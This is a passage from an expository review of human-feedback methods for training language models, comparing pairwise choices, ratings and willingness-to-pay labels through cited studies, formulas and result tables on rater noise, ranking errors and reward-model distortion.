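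Estimation error also depends on which pairs the raters see. It shrinks at the best possible rate if they compare every pair equally often or compare every item with one central item. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a fixed sequence, the worst-case error is larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of items, because errors build up along the sequence.

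### Why scores do not always contain the choices

Scores should be at least as informative as choices, because anyone who has two scores can subtract them to see which item won. No calculation on a set of data can add information about the quantity that produced it (a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality), so choices derived from scores cannot support a better estimate than the scores themselves.

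The theorem is correct, but it applies only if people choose by privately scoring both items and comparing the results. The noise in a choice then comes from two separate scores, so its variance is twice that of a single score (σo² = 2σc²). Even for nearly equal items, where choices do best, the large-sample error from choices would be about 1.57 times the error from scores.

When Shah and colleagues tested people on seven tasks, direct choices usually contained fewer errors than choices derived from other people's scores. A rater can see that one circle is larger than another without estimating the area of either. Choices can therefore work better than scores if seeing two items together removes enough noise to make up for the detail that choices discard. The researchers advise developers to collect a few answers in both formats on items with known values and estimate the two noise levels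 before choosing a format.

### Fine-grained answers need a method that uses them

A finer scale helps only if the learner uses the extra detail. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered every question on an 11-point scale. The researchers then merged points to create five-point and two-point versions of the same answers.

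Researchers used answers from up to 20 of the workers to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method pulled the distribution of the available answers towards the average distribution for all questions. The other used a neural network trained on questions with answers from both groups. The table shows how many fewer people the network needed to match the first method's accuracy.

| Scale | Reduction in raters needed |
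|---|---|
| 2 points | almost none (about 17 instead of 18) |
| 5 points | 44% |
| 11 points | 54% |

Averaging wastes detail because it reduces every grade to a yes or no when estimating each part of the distribution. For example, it estimates the share of people who would answer 3 or less by counting the raters who did. A network can also use the exact grade and learn each rater's habits. If a usually harsh rater gives a middling grade, other people will probably be more positive.

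Many language-model developers reduce graded comparisons to two or three categories, which discards detail about how strong each preference was. Kagrecha and colleagues point out that training a reward model on these reduced labels implicitly averages them. This criticism does not apply to losses that keep the degrees of preference, such as the loss with learned boundaries from Afsharrad and colleagues.

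The network still reduced the number of raters needed by 29% on the five-point scale and 36% on the 11-point scale when the error measures were modelled on those pipelines, which score only the predicted preference for one side. Training the network requires extra ratings. In the researchers' example, a developer who wants 20 ratings for each of 10,000 items would collect 200,000. With the network, the developer would need 14 ratings per item, plus another 20 for each of 1,000 training items. That makes 160,000 in total, or 20% fewer.

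The evidence comes from one dataset of survey questions, not comparisons of chatbot answers, and the researchers did not train a reward model on the results. Every worker answered every question, so the network could learn how each worker used the scale. In a typical annotation project, each worker sees a small share of the items, so the saving could be smaller.

### From information per answer to information per minute

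Answers in different formats take different amounts of time. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, define the information rate of a question as

R = I / E[t]

where I is the expected information in the answer and E[t] is the expected time to give it. They tested the idea on a program that learns to sort words into positive and negative. Simulated raters, built from people's scores for the words, supplied the answers, and a separate crowd study supplied the times. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the last column.

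| Question | Maximum bits | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most extreme of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needs the fewest answers, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. When the program chose questions by their information rate, learning took over 57% less time than with labels alone.

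The same calculation can compare thumbs with pairwise choices. Each choice involves two items, so a given number of choices provides twice as many observations per item as the same number of ratings. If raters compare all pairs equally often and the gaps are similar, choices give the smaller error in a fixed time when

2 · I(choice) / t(choice) > I(rating) / t(rating)

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* points out that ratings also reduce uncertainty about the average utility of all items, which does not help to rank them. A developer who wants a ranking should therefore count only information about differences in utility between items.

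In the human trials of rating-based reinforcement learning, people gave 14 ratings or 8.7 choices a minute. At those speeds, a rating has to carry at least 1.24 times as much information as a choice for ratings to be more informative per minute. The following examples assume the same noise in both formats. Early in training, half the clips might lie 2 units above the grade boundary and half 2 units below. A rating then has a Fisher information of 0.105 and a choice between a good clip and a bad one has 0.018, so ratings give nearly five times as much information per minute. Later, if all the clips lie about 2 units above the boundary and close to one another, a rating still has 0.105 but a choice has nearly 0.25, so choices give about three times as much information per minute.

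## How noisy people are in each format

The comparison of answers per minute assumed that people are equally noisy in both formats, which they usually are not. Suppose a rater gives an item with utility u, seen at time t, the score

score = a + c · u + h(t) + e

Here a is the rater's general leniency, c is how widely the rater spreads scores, h(t) is the drift in the rater's standard during the session, and e is random error. The utility u can also differ between raters because people disagree about what is good. When one rater compares two items side by side, a and h(t) are the same for both and cancel. The spread c changes the size of the difference but not which item wins.

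| Source of variation | Effect on ratings | Effect on pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Moves single scores up or down | Reverses some answers, mostly between similar items |
| Different use of the scale | A strict rater's good item can score no higher than a lenient rater's poor one | Cancels, except in how readily raters declare a tie |
| Drift during a session | The same item scores differently early and late | Cancels if both items are on screen together |
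| Real disagreement | Spreads out the scores for an item | Makes raters choose opposite items |

A contextual score with a fixed reference also removes the effect of a rater's leniency, but raters can still differ in how far from the reference they place the same item.

### Direct choices against converted scores

Shah and colleagues measured errors in both formats on seven tasks. For each task, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, received either a scoring or a comparing version at random. To make the results comparable, they converted each worker's scores into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. They counted a tie as half an error.

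| Task | Errors: direct choices | Errors: converted scores | Median time: choices | Median time: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating the areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
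| Estimating the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those tasks the table gives the share of answers on which workers disagreed. Some of that disagreement may come from differences of taste.

Each converted choice came from two scores by the same worker, so leniency cannot explain the extra errors. Somebody who underestimates every distance by 500 miles still puts the distances in the right order, so the extra errors must come mainly from random error in the separate estimates. For distances, the converted scores did little better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time. Comparing directly helped much less with spelling mistakes, perhaps because a worker still has to count the mistakes in both paragraphs.

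Comparing took less time in every task, from 27% less for taglines to 73% less for spelling. But these times are for the whole task, and the comparing version presented the questions in pairs, so its workers may have given fewer answers.

### Differences in how raters use the scale

Researchers can measure how well raters agree even when no correct answer exists. Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, showed 100 people short videos of an animated speaker whose gestures came from three versions of a machine-learning model. For each of ten pairs, each person chose the video with the more human-like movements, or "equal", and also rated both videos from 1 to 5.

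Averaged over 12 people, choices had a reliability of 0.77 and ratings 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Single judgements were much less reliable, at 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for ratings. People took about 25 seconds per page to choose and 31 seconds to rate, but only the choice interface let them play both videos at once, which may explain the difference.

The reliability figures measure absolute agreement, so part of the gap may come from some raters being more lenient than others, which a developer could correct by adjusting everyone's ratings to the same average. Both formats led to the same conclusion about which change to the model had harmed the gestures more, although their rankings of individual videos correlated at only 0.46.

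Even experts differ widely in how they use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The paintings fell into three categories of 50, with five experts for each. The experts graded every painting from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs per category, with ties allowed.

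The experts could consult reference paintings that illustrated each grade. Their average grades still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme grades (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The three panels saw different paintings, which may account for some of this variation, but each category contained a mix of good, medium and poor work.

To compare grades with choices, the researchers converted each expert's grades into choices on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of the direct choices and 28.7% of the converted ones. The conversion removes differences in leniency between experts, but it creates ties whenever two paintings have the same grade. An expert who spread 50 paintings evenly over five grades would tie 18% of all possible pairs, and one who gave mostly 1s and 5s would tie many more. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the small number of grades.

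The direct choices also contained real disagreement. When experts saw a pair again, they gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time. If the five experts on a panel had identical opinions and differed only through random error, they would have been unanimous on about half the pairs, even if all of them were as inconsistent as the least consistent expert. They were actually unanimous on 42.4%. If experts remembered their earlier answers, the repeat figures are too high and this calculation overstates the real disagreement. Some of the difference may also come from ties, because one expert never declared a tie while another declared one for 25.7% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study in which ratings and rankings from the same people often contradicted each other, a problem that also occurs with language-model answers.

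### Combining the experts' choices and grades

Zhao and colleagues used the choices to order the paintings and a few of the grades to set their level on the grading scale. For each quality in each category, they picked as anchors the three to six paintings that the experts agreed on most closely among those with average grades near 2, 3 or 4. They avoided anchors at 1 and 5 because the ends of the scale might distort the result.

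Every painting started with a score q of 1,500, and the researchers updated the scores with Elo, a rule for rating chess players:

q(i) ← q(i) + K · (o − σ((q(i) − q(j)) / τ))

where o is 1 if painting i wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses, K is the step size, and τ sets the scale. With K = 32, a painting that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points and the opponent loses 16. After each pass through all the pairs, every anchor moved 15% of the way back to a target set by its grade, with targets 400 points apart for neighbouring grades. An anchor 100 points below its target would therefore rise by 15. A final step converted the scores to the original scale:

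grade = 1 + 4 · σ(v · q + w)

where v and w are constants fitted to the anchors.

As a check, the researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model with ties, using the same anchors. The two methods' final grades differed by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 when neither used anchors. The anchors mainly affected the level of the grades, since the two methods ranked the paintings almost identically with or without them. The result therefore depends little on the choice of method, but the grades could still be wrong because both methods used the same choices and anchors. If all the experts are too generous, the combined grades will be too.

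### How earlier items change later scores

A rater's standard can also shift during a session. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, showed crowd workers ten circles one at a time and asked how large each was relative to the whole set. Workers answered on a ten-step scale, from the smallest tenth to the largest, and could not change earlier answers. One group of 25 saw five small circles and then five large ones. Another 25 saw the five large circles and then the same five again. The first group rated the last five circles 8.99 on average, and the second group rated the same circles 6.78.

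Some of that difference is correct, because the task was to judge each circle against its own set. The large circles were the top half of the first group's set, so their scores should have averaged 8. In the second group's set every size appeared twice, so the average should have been 5.5. The second group alone provides better evidence of drift, because its average score for the large circles fell from 7.94 on first viewing to 6.78 on the second.

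In another experiment, 50 workers saw five circles whose sizes ranked 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, with 1 the smallest. The last circle was larger than the first but came after three larger ones, and only 10 workers scored the two in the right order. At the end, the researchers asked which of the two was larger. Of the 25 workers who answered correctly, 16 had given scores that implied the opposite. This suggests people can know the answer to a pairwise question and still get it wrong in their scores. However, guessing would also produce about 25 correct answers, so some of those 16 may have just guessed right.

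Wang and Pananjady model this behaviour with a simple rule. If the t-th item ranks r-th from the bottom among the items so far, its score is

score = r / (t + 1) + noise

The first item gets 1/2 whatever its size, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. If circles of sizes 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2 appear in that order, the last is the second smallest of five, so it gets 2/6, less than the 1/2 given to the smaller circle that came first.

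For each item, the correction finds the rank r for which r / (t + 1) is closest to the score, then inserts the item at that position among the earlier ones. A score of 1/3 for the fifth circle gives a rank of 2, which correctly places it just above the first circle. Without noise, this recovers the true order exactly.

Real raters start with expectations, so the researchers extended the rule by assuming that each rater has already seen n₀ imaginary items. The formula becomes r / (n₀ + t + 1), and a larger n₀ means a smaller correction. With the ten circles, the method overcorrected when n₀ was 0, but when n₀ was 5 or 10, it ranked the circles more accurately than the raw scores did. The researchers could compare these settings because they knew the circles' true sizes, but a developer usually would not have true values to check against.

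In a further experiment, 240 workers between them saw five circles in every possible order, and the correction did worse than the raw scores. The correction is therefore most useful when an unusual order affects the scores and the developer cannot change that order, as in a competition. Otherwise, a developer can average out much of the drift by shuffling the items separately for each rater. Wang and Pananjady recommend their method as a prompt to recheck surprising scores, not as a replacement for the scores.

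### When choices give the wrong ranking

Side-by-side choices remove leniency and drift, but they are vulnerable to differences in how easily raters notice what matters. With β again standing for attention and d for the gap in utility, Xing's full model gives the log-odds of choosing the first item as

log-odds = η + β · d

η is any habit of favouring one item for other reasons, such as its length or position on the screen. In the painting study, every expert chose painting A more than half the time (52.8% to 70.0%). If the software assigned positions at random, that would be such a habit.

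When attention is the same for every pair, it only stretches or shrinks the fitted utilities. When it varies, the fitted ranking can be wrong even if most raters choose the better item in every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true utilities are 2, 1 and 0. One version of it has these values:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
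| Best against middle | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Best against worst | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Middle against worst | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

With 100 comparisons per pair, the best answer wins 120 times, the middle one 128 times and the worst 52 times. The Bradley–Terry fit depends on total wins, so it gives the middle answer a utility of 1.11 and the best answer 0.98, relative to 0 for the worst. The middle answer ranks first because its advantage over the worst is easy to see. More data of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain. A rule that selects the answer preferred by a majority over every rival would choose correctly here, so the error comes from combining the pairs into one score per answer.

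A developer cannot identify the cause from the choices alone. Xing proved that if attention and habits can both vary freely between pairs, any set of utilities is consistent with any set of choice probabilities. The developer needs other evidence, such as answers from raters with more time or better tools for checking.

Differences in attention can produce cycles in people's choices, which no single score per item can reproduce. Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models, after excluding ties and rarely compared pairs. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds (measured by their squares), compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where sampling noise was the only cause of cycles. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008) and largest for coding questions, where answers may take more effort to check.

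The same measure is 31% in the three-answer example, so the Arena votes are much closer to a consistent ranking than the example. Xing also cautions that pooling votes from different people and prompts can create cycles even when every voter pays attention. But a low figure does not rule out bias. If voters always favour longer answers to the same degree, no cycles appear, and the Bradley–Terry model treats length as quality.

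None of this shows that ratings are better than comparisons. Xing's analysis does not cover ratings, and a rater who overlooks a factual error when comparing two answers may also overlook it when rating one.

### When averaging ratings is enough

Averaging can make ratings accurate even when individual raters differ considerably. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate from 1 to 5 how well ten captions matched their images. The correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.654. The group's average rating for each caption correlated at 0.931 with the reference scores, which were averages of other people's ratings.

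The Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics explains the improvement. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of n ratings has reliability

n · ρ / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

With ρ = 0.654 and n = 8, this is 0.94. Having the same eight people rate every caption helped, because one person's leniency then raises all the averages equally. If different people rate different captions, some averages will be higher only because those captions had more lenient raters. Averaging also does not remove a bias that the raters share. These eight people were stricter than the reference raters by about 0.4 points on average, which lowers the scores but does not change the order of the captions.

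The same people also made ten choices between captioned images and ten between two captions for the same image. The researchers converted the ratings into choices to compare agreement. Two raters agreed 85% of the time on the converted ratings, 95% on choices between different images and 90% on choices between captions for one image.

The 95% is partly due to easy questions, because the pairs of different images were 2.57 points apart on average in the reference scores. The captions for one image were only 1.16 points apart, slightly closer than the rated items, which differed by 1.39. The fairer comparison is therefore between 90% for choices and 85% for ratings, a small advantage in a very small study. Choices were faster than ratings by less than a second on average, though each required reading two captions. Minni and colleagues suggest that the extra reading masked a larger difference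 in decision time.

None of these studies identifies how many ratings must be averaged before they become more accurate than pairwise choices. If raters give the same number of answers in each format, there may be no such point, because in Shah and colleagues' theory the error falls at the same rate in both. Ratings do better only if a single rating is nearly as precise as a choice, or if raters can give enough additional ratings for the same effort.

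The Spearman–Brown formula implies that about 25 people in the gesture study would have to rate each video for their average rating to be as reliable as 12 people's choices (0.77). At the recorded speeds, the ratings would take about two and a half times as much rater time as the choices. The estimate is rough because the reliability of the ratings concerns the quality of one video, while the reliability of the choices concerns the difference between two.

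In the painting study, by contrast, grades were much faster to collect. The 15 experts spent about 108 hours on choices and 7 on grades. The ranking from one expert's choices had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' choices. The ranking from three experts' grades had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' grades, and those three experts' grades took about a fifth as long to collect as one expert's choices. But three experts make up more of a five-person panel than one does, which raises the correlation, and each format was compared with its own panel ranking. The result shows that grades from a few experts can quickly approximate a panel's grades, but not that they are closer to the truth than choices.

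Shah and colleagues ran the most direct test, using three tasks with known answers. They repeatedly drew five workers from each format, fitted utilities to their responses, and rescaled the results to between −1 and 1. The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) and the rank correlation with the true order (higher is better).

| Task | Squared error: choices | Squared error: scores | Rank correlation: choices | Rank correlation: scores |
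|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Scores did better than choices only on the squared error for spelling mistakes. The difference was 0.008, far smaller than the standard deviation between draws (0.122 for choices and 0.207 for scores). Choices gave the better order in all three tasks and were much better for distances, where converted scores had also produced far more errors than direct choices. On spelling, workers who gave scores also took 3.6 times as long as those who made choices.

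## What a record of wins and losses cannot reveal

Direct choices usually put items in a better order than scores did, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that anyone who trains a language model needs to know more than the order. Training changes the answers to many prompts at once, and can improve some while making others worse. To decide whether a change is worth making, the developer has to know how much each improvement matters, which a list of winning answers does not show.

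### Two wins out of three for the worse model

Suppose two models differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a mistake in some medical advice, and Model B improves the style of two other answers. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2. The last column of the table adds a case in which the medical mistake is trivial.

| Prompt | Better answer | Value if the mistake is dangerous | Value if the mistake is trivial |
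|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Model A | 100 | 0.3 |
| Second prompt | Model B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | Model B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better model overall | | A, by 99.6 | B, by 0.1 |

A rater who picks the better answer to each prompt records one win for A and two for B, whether B's mistake is trivial or dangerous. Counting wins selects B, which is right if the mistake is trivial but badly wrong if it is dangerous.

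The theorem shows that no training method can always select the most preferred of the available models if the data record only which answer to a prompt is better. The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model A answers the first prompt better, and Model B answers the second better. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B. They would label every pair of answers identically, so any training method would receive the same data from both and return the same model, which would be the wrong one for one of them. More labels would not help, because the developers would agree on those too.

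### When order is enough

The proof depends on the developer having to trade better answers to some prompts for worse answers to others. If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, a developer could find it from the order of the answers alone. The order is also enough for someone who generates many answers to one prompt and keeps the best. Sun and colleagues have this use in mind when they argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly.

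Whitfill and Slocum tested whether real training involves trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training made some predictions worse, but this may have been avoidable, since a larger network or other settings might have improved them all. Trade-offs arise more dependably from the usual limit on how far a model may move from its starting point. If the limit applies to the total movement, training has to favour some prompts over others.

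Choosing between actions with uncertain outcomes also requires more than a ranking of those outcomes. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of one action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and another that is always mediocre.

### Inferring importance from disagreement

The theorem covers labels that only name the better answer. With the Bradley–Terry model, a developer can also use the noise in raters' choices to infer how much better one answer is than another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that comparisons with this kind of noise narrow down the reward function more than noiseless comparisons do. The result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real data meet either condition.

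One objection to the assumed form of the noise is that raters will reject both a spelling slip and a dangerous medical error nearly every time. Consider a Bradley–Terry model with a separate accuracy β for each question, where the probability of choosing the better answer depends on β times the gap in value between the two answers. Suppose that correcting the slip is worth 0.2 and that raters spot it easily, with β = 25. Correcting the medical error is worth 100, but noticing it takes some knowledge, so β = 0.05. The product is 5 in both cases, and raters choose the better answer 99.3% of the time. A fit that uses β = 1 throughout therefore gives both corrections a gap of 5, although one matters 500 times as much as the other. Repeating the questions would not reveal the difference, because the expected rate is 99.3% for both.

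Even when β is the same for every question, choices measure large gaps poorly. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers of similar quality, but a developer who wants to identify the most important improvements needs to measure the large gaps.

Economists have a more general version of the objection. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out that without assumptions about the noise, a person's choices are not enough to tell even which option they prefer. Suppose a rater perceives the gap between two answers as +1 (in favour of the first) on 60% of occasions and −4 on the other 40%. The rater chooses the first answer 60% of the time, although the average gap is −1, which favours the second.

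Response times can rule out such cases, because this rater's stronger impressions would make choices of the second answer faster than choices of the first. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that if a share p of the choices go to the first answer, a developer can conclude that it is at least as good as the second whenever

F₂(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F₁(t) for every time t

where F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the shares of each answer's choices that take no longer than t. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, but it establishes only which answer is better, not by how much.

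The other condition, unlimited data, fails because most datasets have one label per pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the vast majority of preference datasets at the time either used a single rater or released only the raters' combined verdict. With one label, the winner of a pair has never lost to the other answer, so the best-fitting gap is again infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO has the same problem when no answer appears in more than one pair and the model is flexible enough to treat each answer separately. The penalty for moving away from the starting model only slows the growth of the implied reward gaps.

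A reward model can recover choice frequencies from a record of wins and losses by pooling similar pairs, as Sun and colleagues proved. Whitfill and Slocum's conclusion that nobody can recover them holds only for one pair in isolation. Pooling does not, however, recover the link between frequency and importance. If raters nearly always reject both spelling slips and medical errors, even perfectly learned frequencies do not show which matters more.

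Whitfill and Slocum also asked people how much various improvements were worth. The distribution of answers was more sharply peaked than the logistic and had thinner tails, which the researchers count as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of the same pair and implies nothing about how the gaps in value vary from one pair to another.

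### How much utility the missing information costs

The impossibility theorem concerns a single developer's preferences and does not measure the loss from picking the wrong model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure that loss when users want different things. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every user follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the same β.

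Those assumptions favor pairwise choices, but some information is still lost. Suppose that 20% of users give answer X a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 80% give X a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.1. With β = 5, the small group chooses X 99% of the time and the large group 38% of the time, so X wins half of its comparisons. All the other pairs also split evenly. The average utility of X is 0.20 and that of every other answer is 0.08, but a developer who gets one comparison from each anonymous user cannot tell that X is better on average. This happens because the logistic function flattens as the utility gap grows. The small group's gap is ten times as large as the large group's, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from one half.

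Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. If one person compared the same pairs many times, the choices would reveal that person's utilities and the distortion could fall to 1.

Standard reward modelling can do much worse than the bound, because it fits one utility function to everybody. Take three answers and β = 5 again:

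| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | |

If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the fitted reward is higher for Y than for X, even though users would choose X over Y 71% of the time. This mistake does no harm as long as the model can learn to write Z. But if the starting model almost never writes Z and the trained model has to stay close to it, only X and Y are within reach, and optimisation favours Y, whose average utility is less than a sixth of X's. Gölz and colleagues used an example of this kind to prove that the distortion of reward modelling can grow exponentially with β.

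An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. It does not fit utilities, and its distortion exactly matches the lower bound. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this guarantee also holds when developers penalise movement from the starting model instead of forbidding it. A better method can therefore reduce the loss, but it cannot remove the part that comes from the data.

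In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid some trade-offs between people by giving different groups of users different answers. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with ratings they had held back. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures show that a real population can lose far less than the worst case, at least with only four options.

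### Asking what the better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting the missing magnitudes directly. Their raters put the better of two answers on top and then entered a number, the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this willingness to pay. The loss for a payment w is

L = (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where r is the learned reward, x the prompt, y′ the better answer and y the worse one. If the current gap is 0.5 for every pair, a payment of 100 pushes the gap up with a force of 199, while a payment of 0.2 pushes it down with a force of 0.6. The Bradley–Terry loss would push both gaps up with the same force of 0.38. The researchers also made a version of DPO, called CDPO, that fits differences in the implied reward to the payments.

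They proved that maximising the average fitted reward selects the most preferred model if the payments are accurate for every pair of answers to every prompt. Payments do not show how good the answers to a prompt are overall, but this does not affect the choice of model because every model answers the same prompts.

The dataset contains more than 25,000 pairs of answers, mostly to ordinary chatbot questions. Five raters produced it for about $15 an hour, and each pair in the training data was labeled by only one of them. For some pairs, the raters used a reference improvement with a fixed value of 1 instead of money. They reported informally that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. One rater gave 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper list of data structures, while another label was only 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term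 "nuclear family".

The researchers trained one model on the payments and another on the choices alone, then compared each model's reward gaps with held-out payments. The mean squared error of the model trained on payments was 56% lower. They take this as evidence that payments contain information about importance, but the test favours the model trained to predict payments. If the payments and the other model's reward gaps had the same average, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation, that model's mean squared error would be 2. A model that always predicted the average payment would have an error of 1, which is 50% lower, even though it would predict the same payment for important and trivial improvements. Comparing rank correlations would have been fairer.

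### Results with trained models

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a rater could read everything and say which model was better overall. The same raters also made choices and named payments for each prompt. In 401 trials, CDPO, which uses the payments, favoured the model that the rater preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO, which uses only the choices. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16, with both counted as right when the rater had no preference. Payments therefore helped when the methods disagreed, but choices alone were usually enough. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after it showed promising results.

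In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied the labels and also scored the trained models. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But CDPO received the exact reward gaps, while DPO received only which response had the higher reward. Because those simulated choices contained no errors, they lacked the disagreements from which the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a gap.

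The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rated how important each improvement was and classified it as substance or style. Arena-Hard measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by Claude's rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
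| Preferred answer, substantive improvements | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, stylistic improvements | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. CDPO was right about as often as DPO, but more often on the pairs that mattered and less often on style. Most of the differences are small, and the researchers give no margins of error. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 55% more comparisons than DPO, but both models lost the great majority. The results also depended heavily on how strongly training penalized moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, CDPO scored 65.0% on the first measure and DPO scored 50.0%, but with a stronger one both scored 34.0%.

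### Is money a usable scale?

The raters paid no real money, and people may offer more when the money is imaginary. Whitfill and Slocum reply that economists have often found that stated and real payments are broadly similar. Uniform exaggeration would do no harm, because doubling every payment leaves the ranking of models unchanged. But exaggeration that varies by subject would be harmful. If raters tripled only their health-related payments, the trained model would give health too much weight.

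Wealth is a harder problem. The theory assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money, so another dollar is worth the same to a rater however much they have already spent. This is reasonable for small sums but doubtful for a correction that might prevent serious harm, because the amount a rater offers may depend on what they can afford. A rich rater's payments would also count for more than a poor one's. The researchers therefore divide each rater's payments by their standard deviation, which gives someone who offers $1, $2 and $3 the same influence as someone who offers $10, $20 and $30.

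Whitfill and Slocum justify dividing by the standard deviation by proving that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which model is best. The proof applies to one person's preferences. When several people contribute, the division treats every rater as caring equally about answer quality, so a rater who really did care more would lose influence. Whitfill and Slocum formally avoid this problem by treating the labels as estimates of a single developer's preferences. However, their raters agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples, so the labels probably mix several people's priorities.

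The squared loss also lets a typing error have a large effect on training, because its force grows with the size of the payment. Someone who types 500 instead of 5 affects training about a hundred times as much as intended. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the force from a mistaken choice never exceeds 1.

### Choices that reveal magnitudes

Raters can also reveal magnitudes without naming a number if they choose between gambles. Suppose the three summaries have utilities A = 2.0, B = 1.5 and C = 0, and a rater can choose either B for certain or a gamble between A and C. The rater should be indifferent when the gamble gives A with a probability of 75%, since 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.5. That probability shows that B lies three-quarters of the way from C to A. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* builds on the classical result that such choices determine utility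 up to its zero point and unit. Whitfill and Slocum suggest gambles as future work. Choosing between gambles becomes awkward when the improvements are very unequal, because a rater would have to compare a certain improvement in style with a 1 in 500 chance of correcting the medical error.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, keep the answers binary but change the question. The rater sees two comparisons, possibly from different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. The loss is

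L = −log σ(gap in the stronger pair − gap in the weaker pair)

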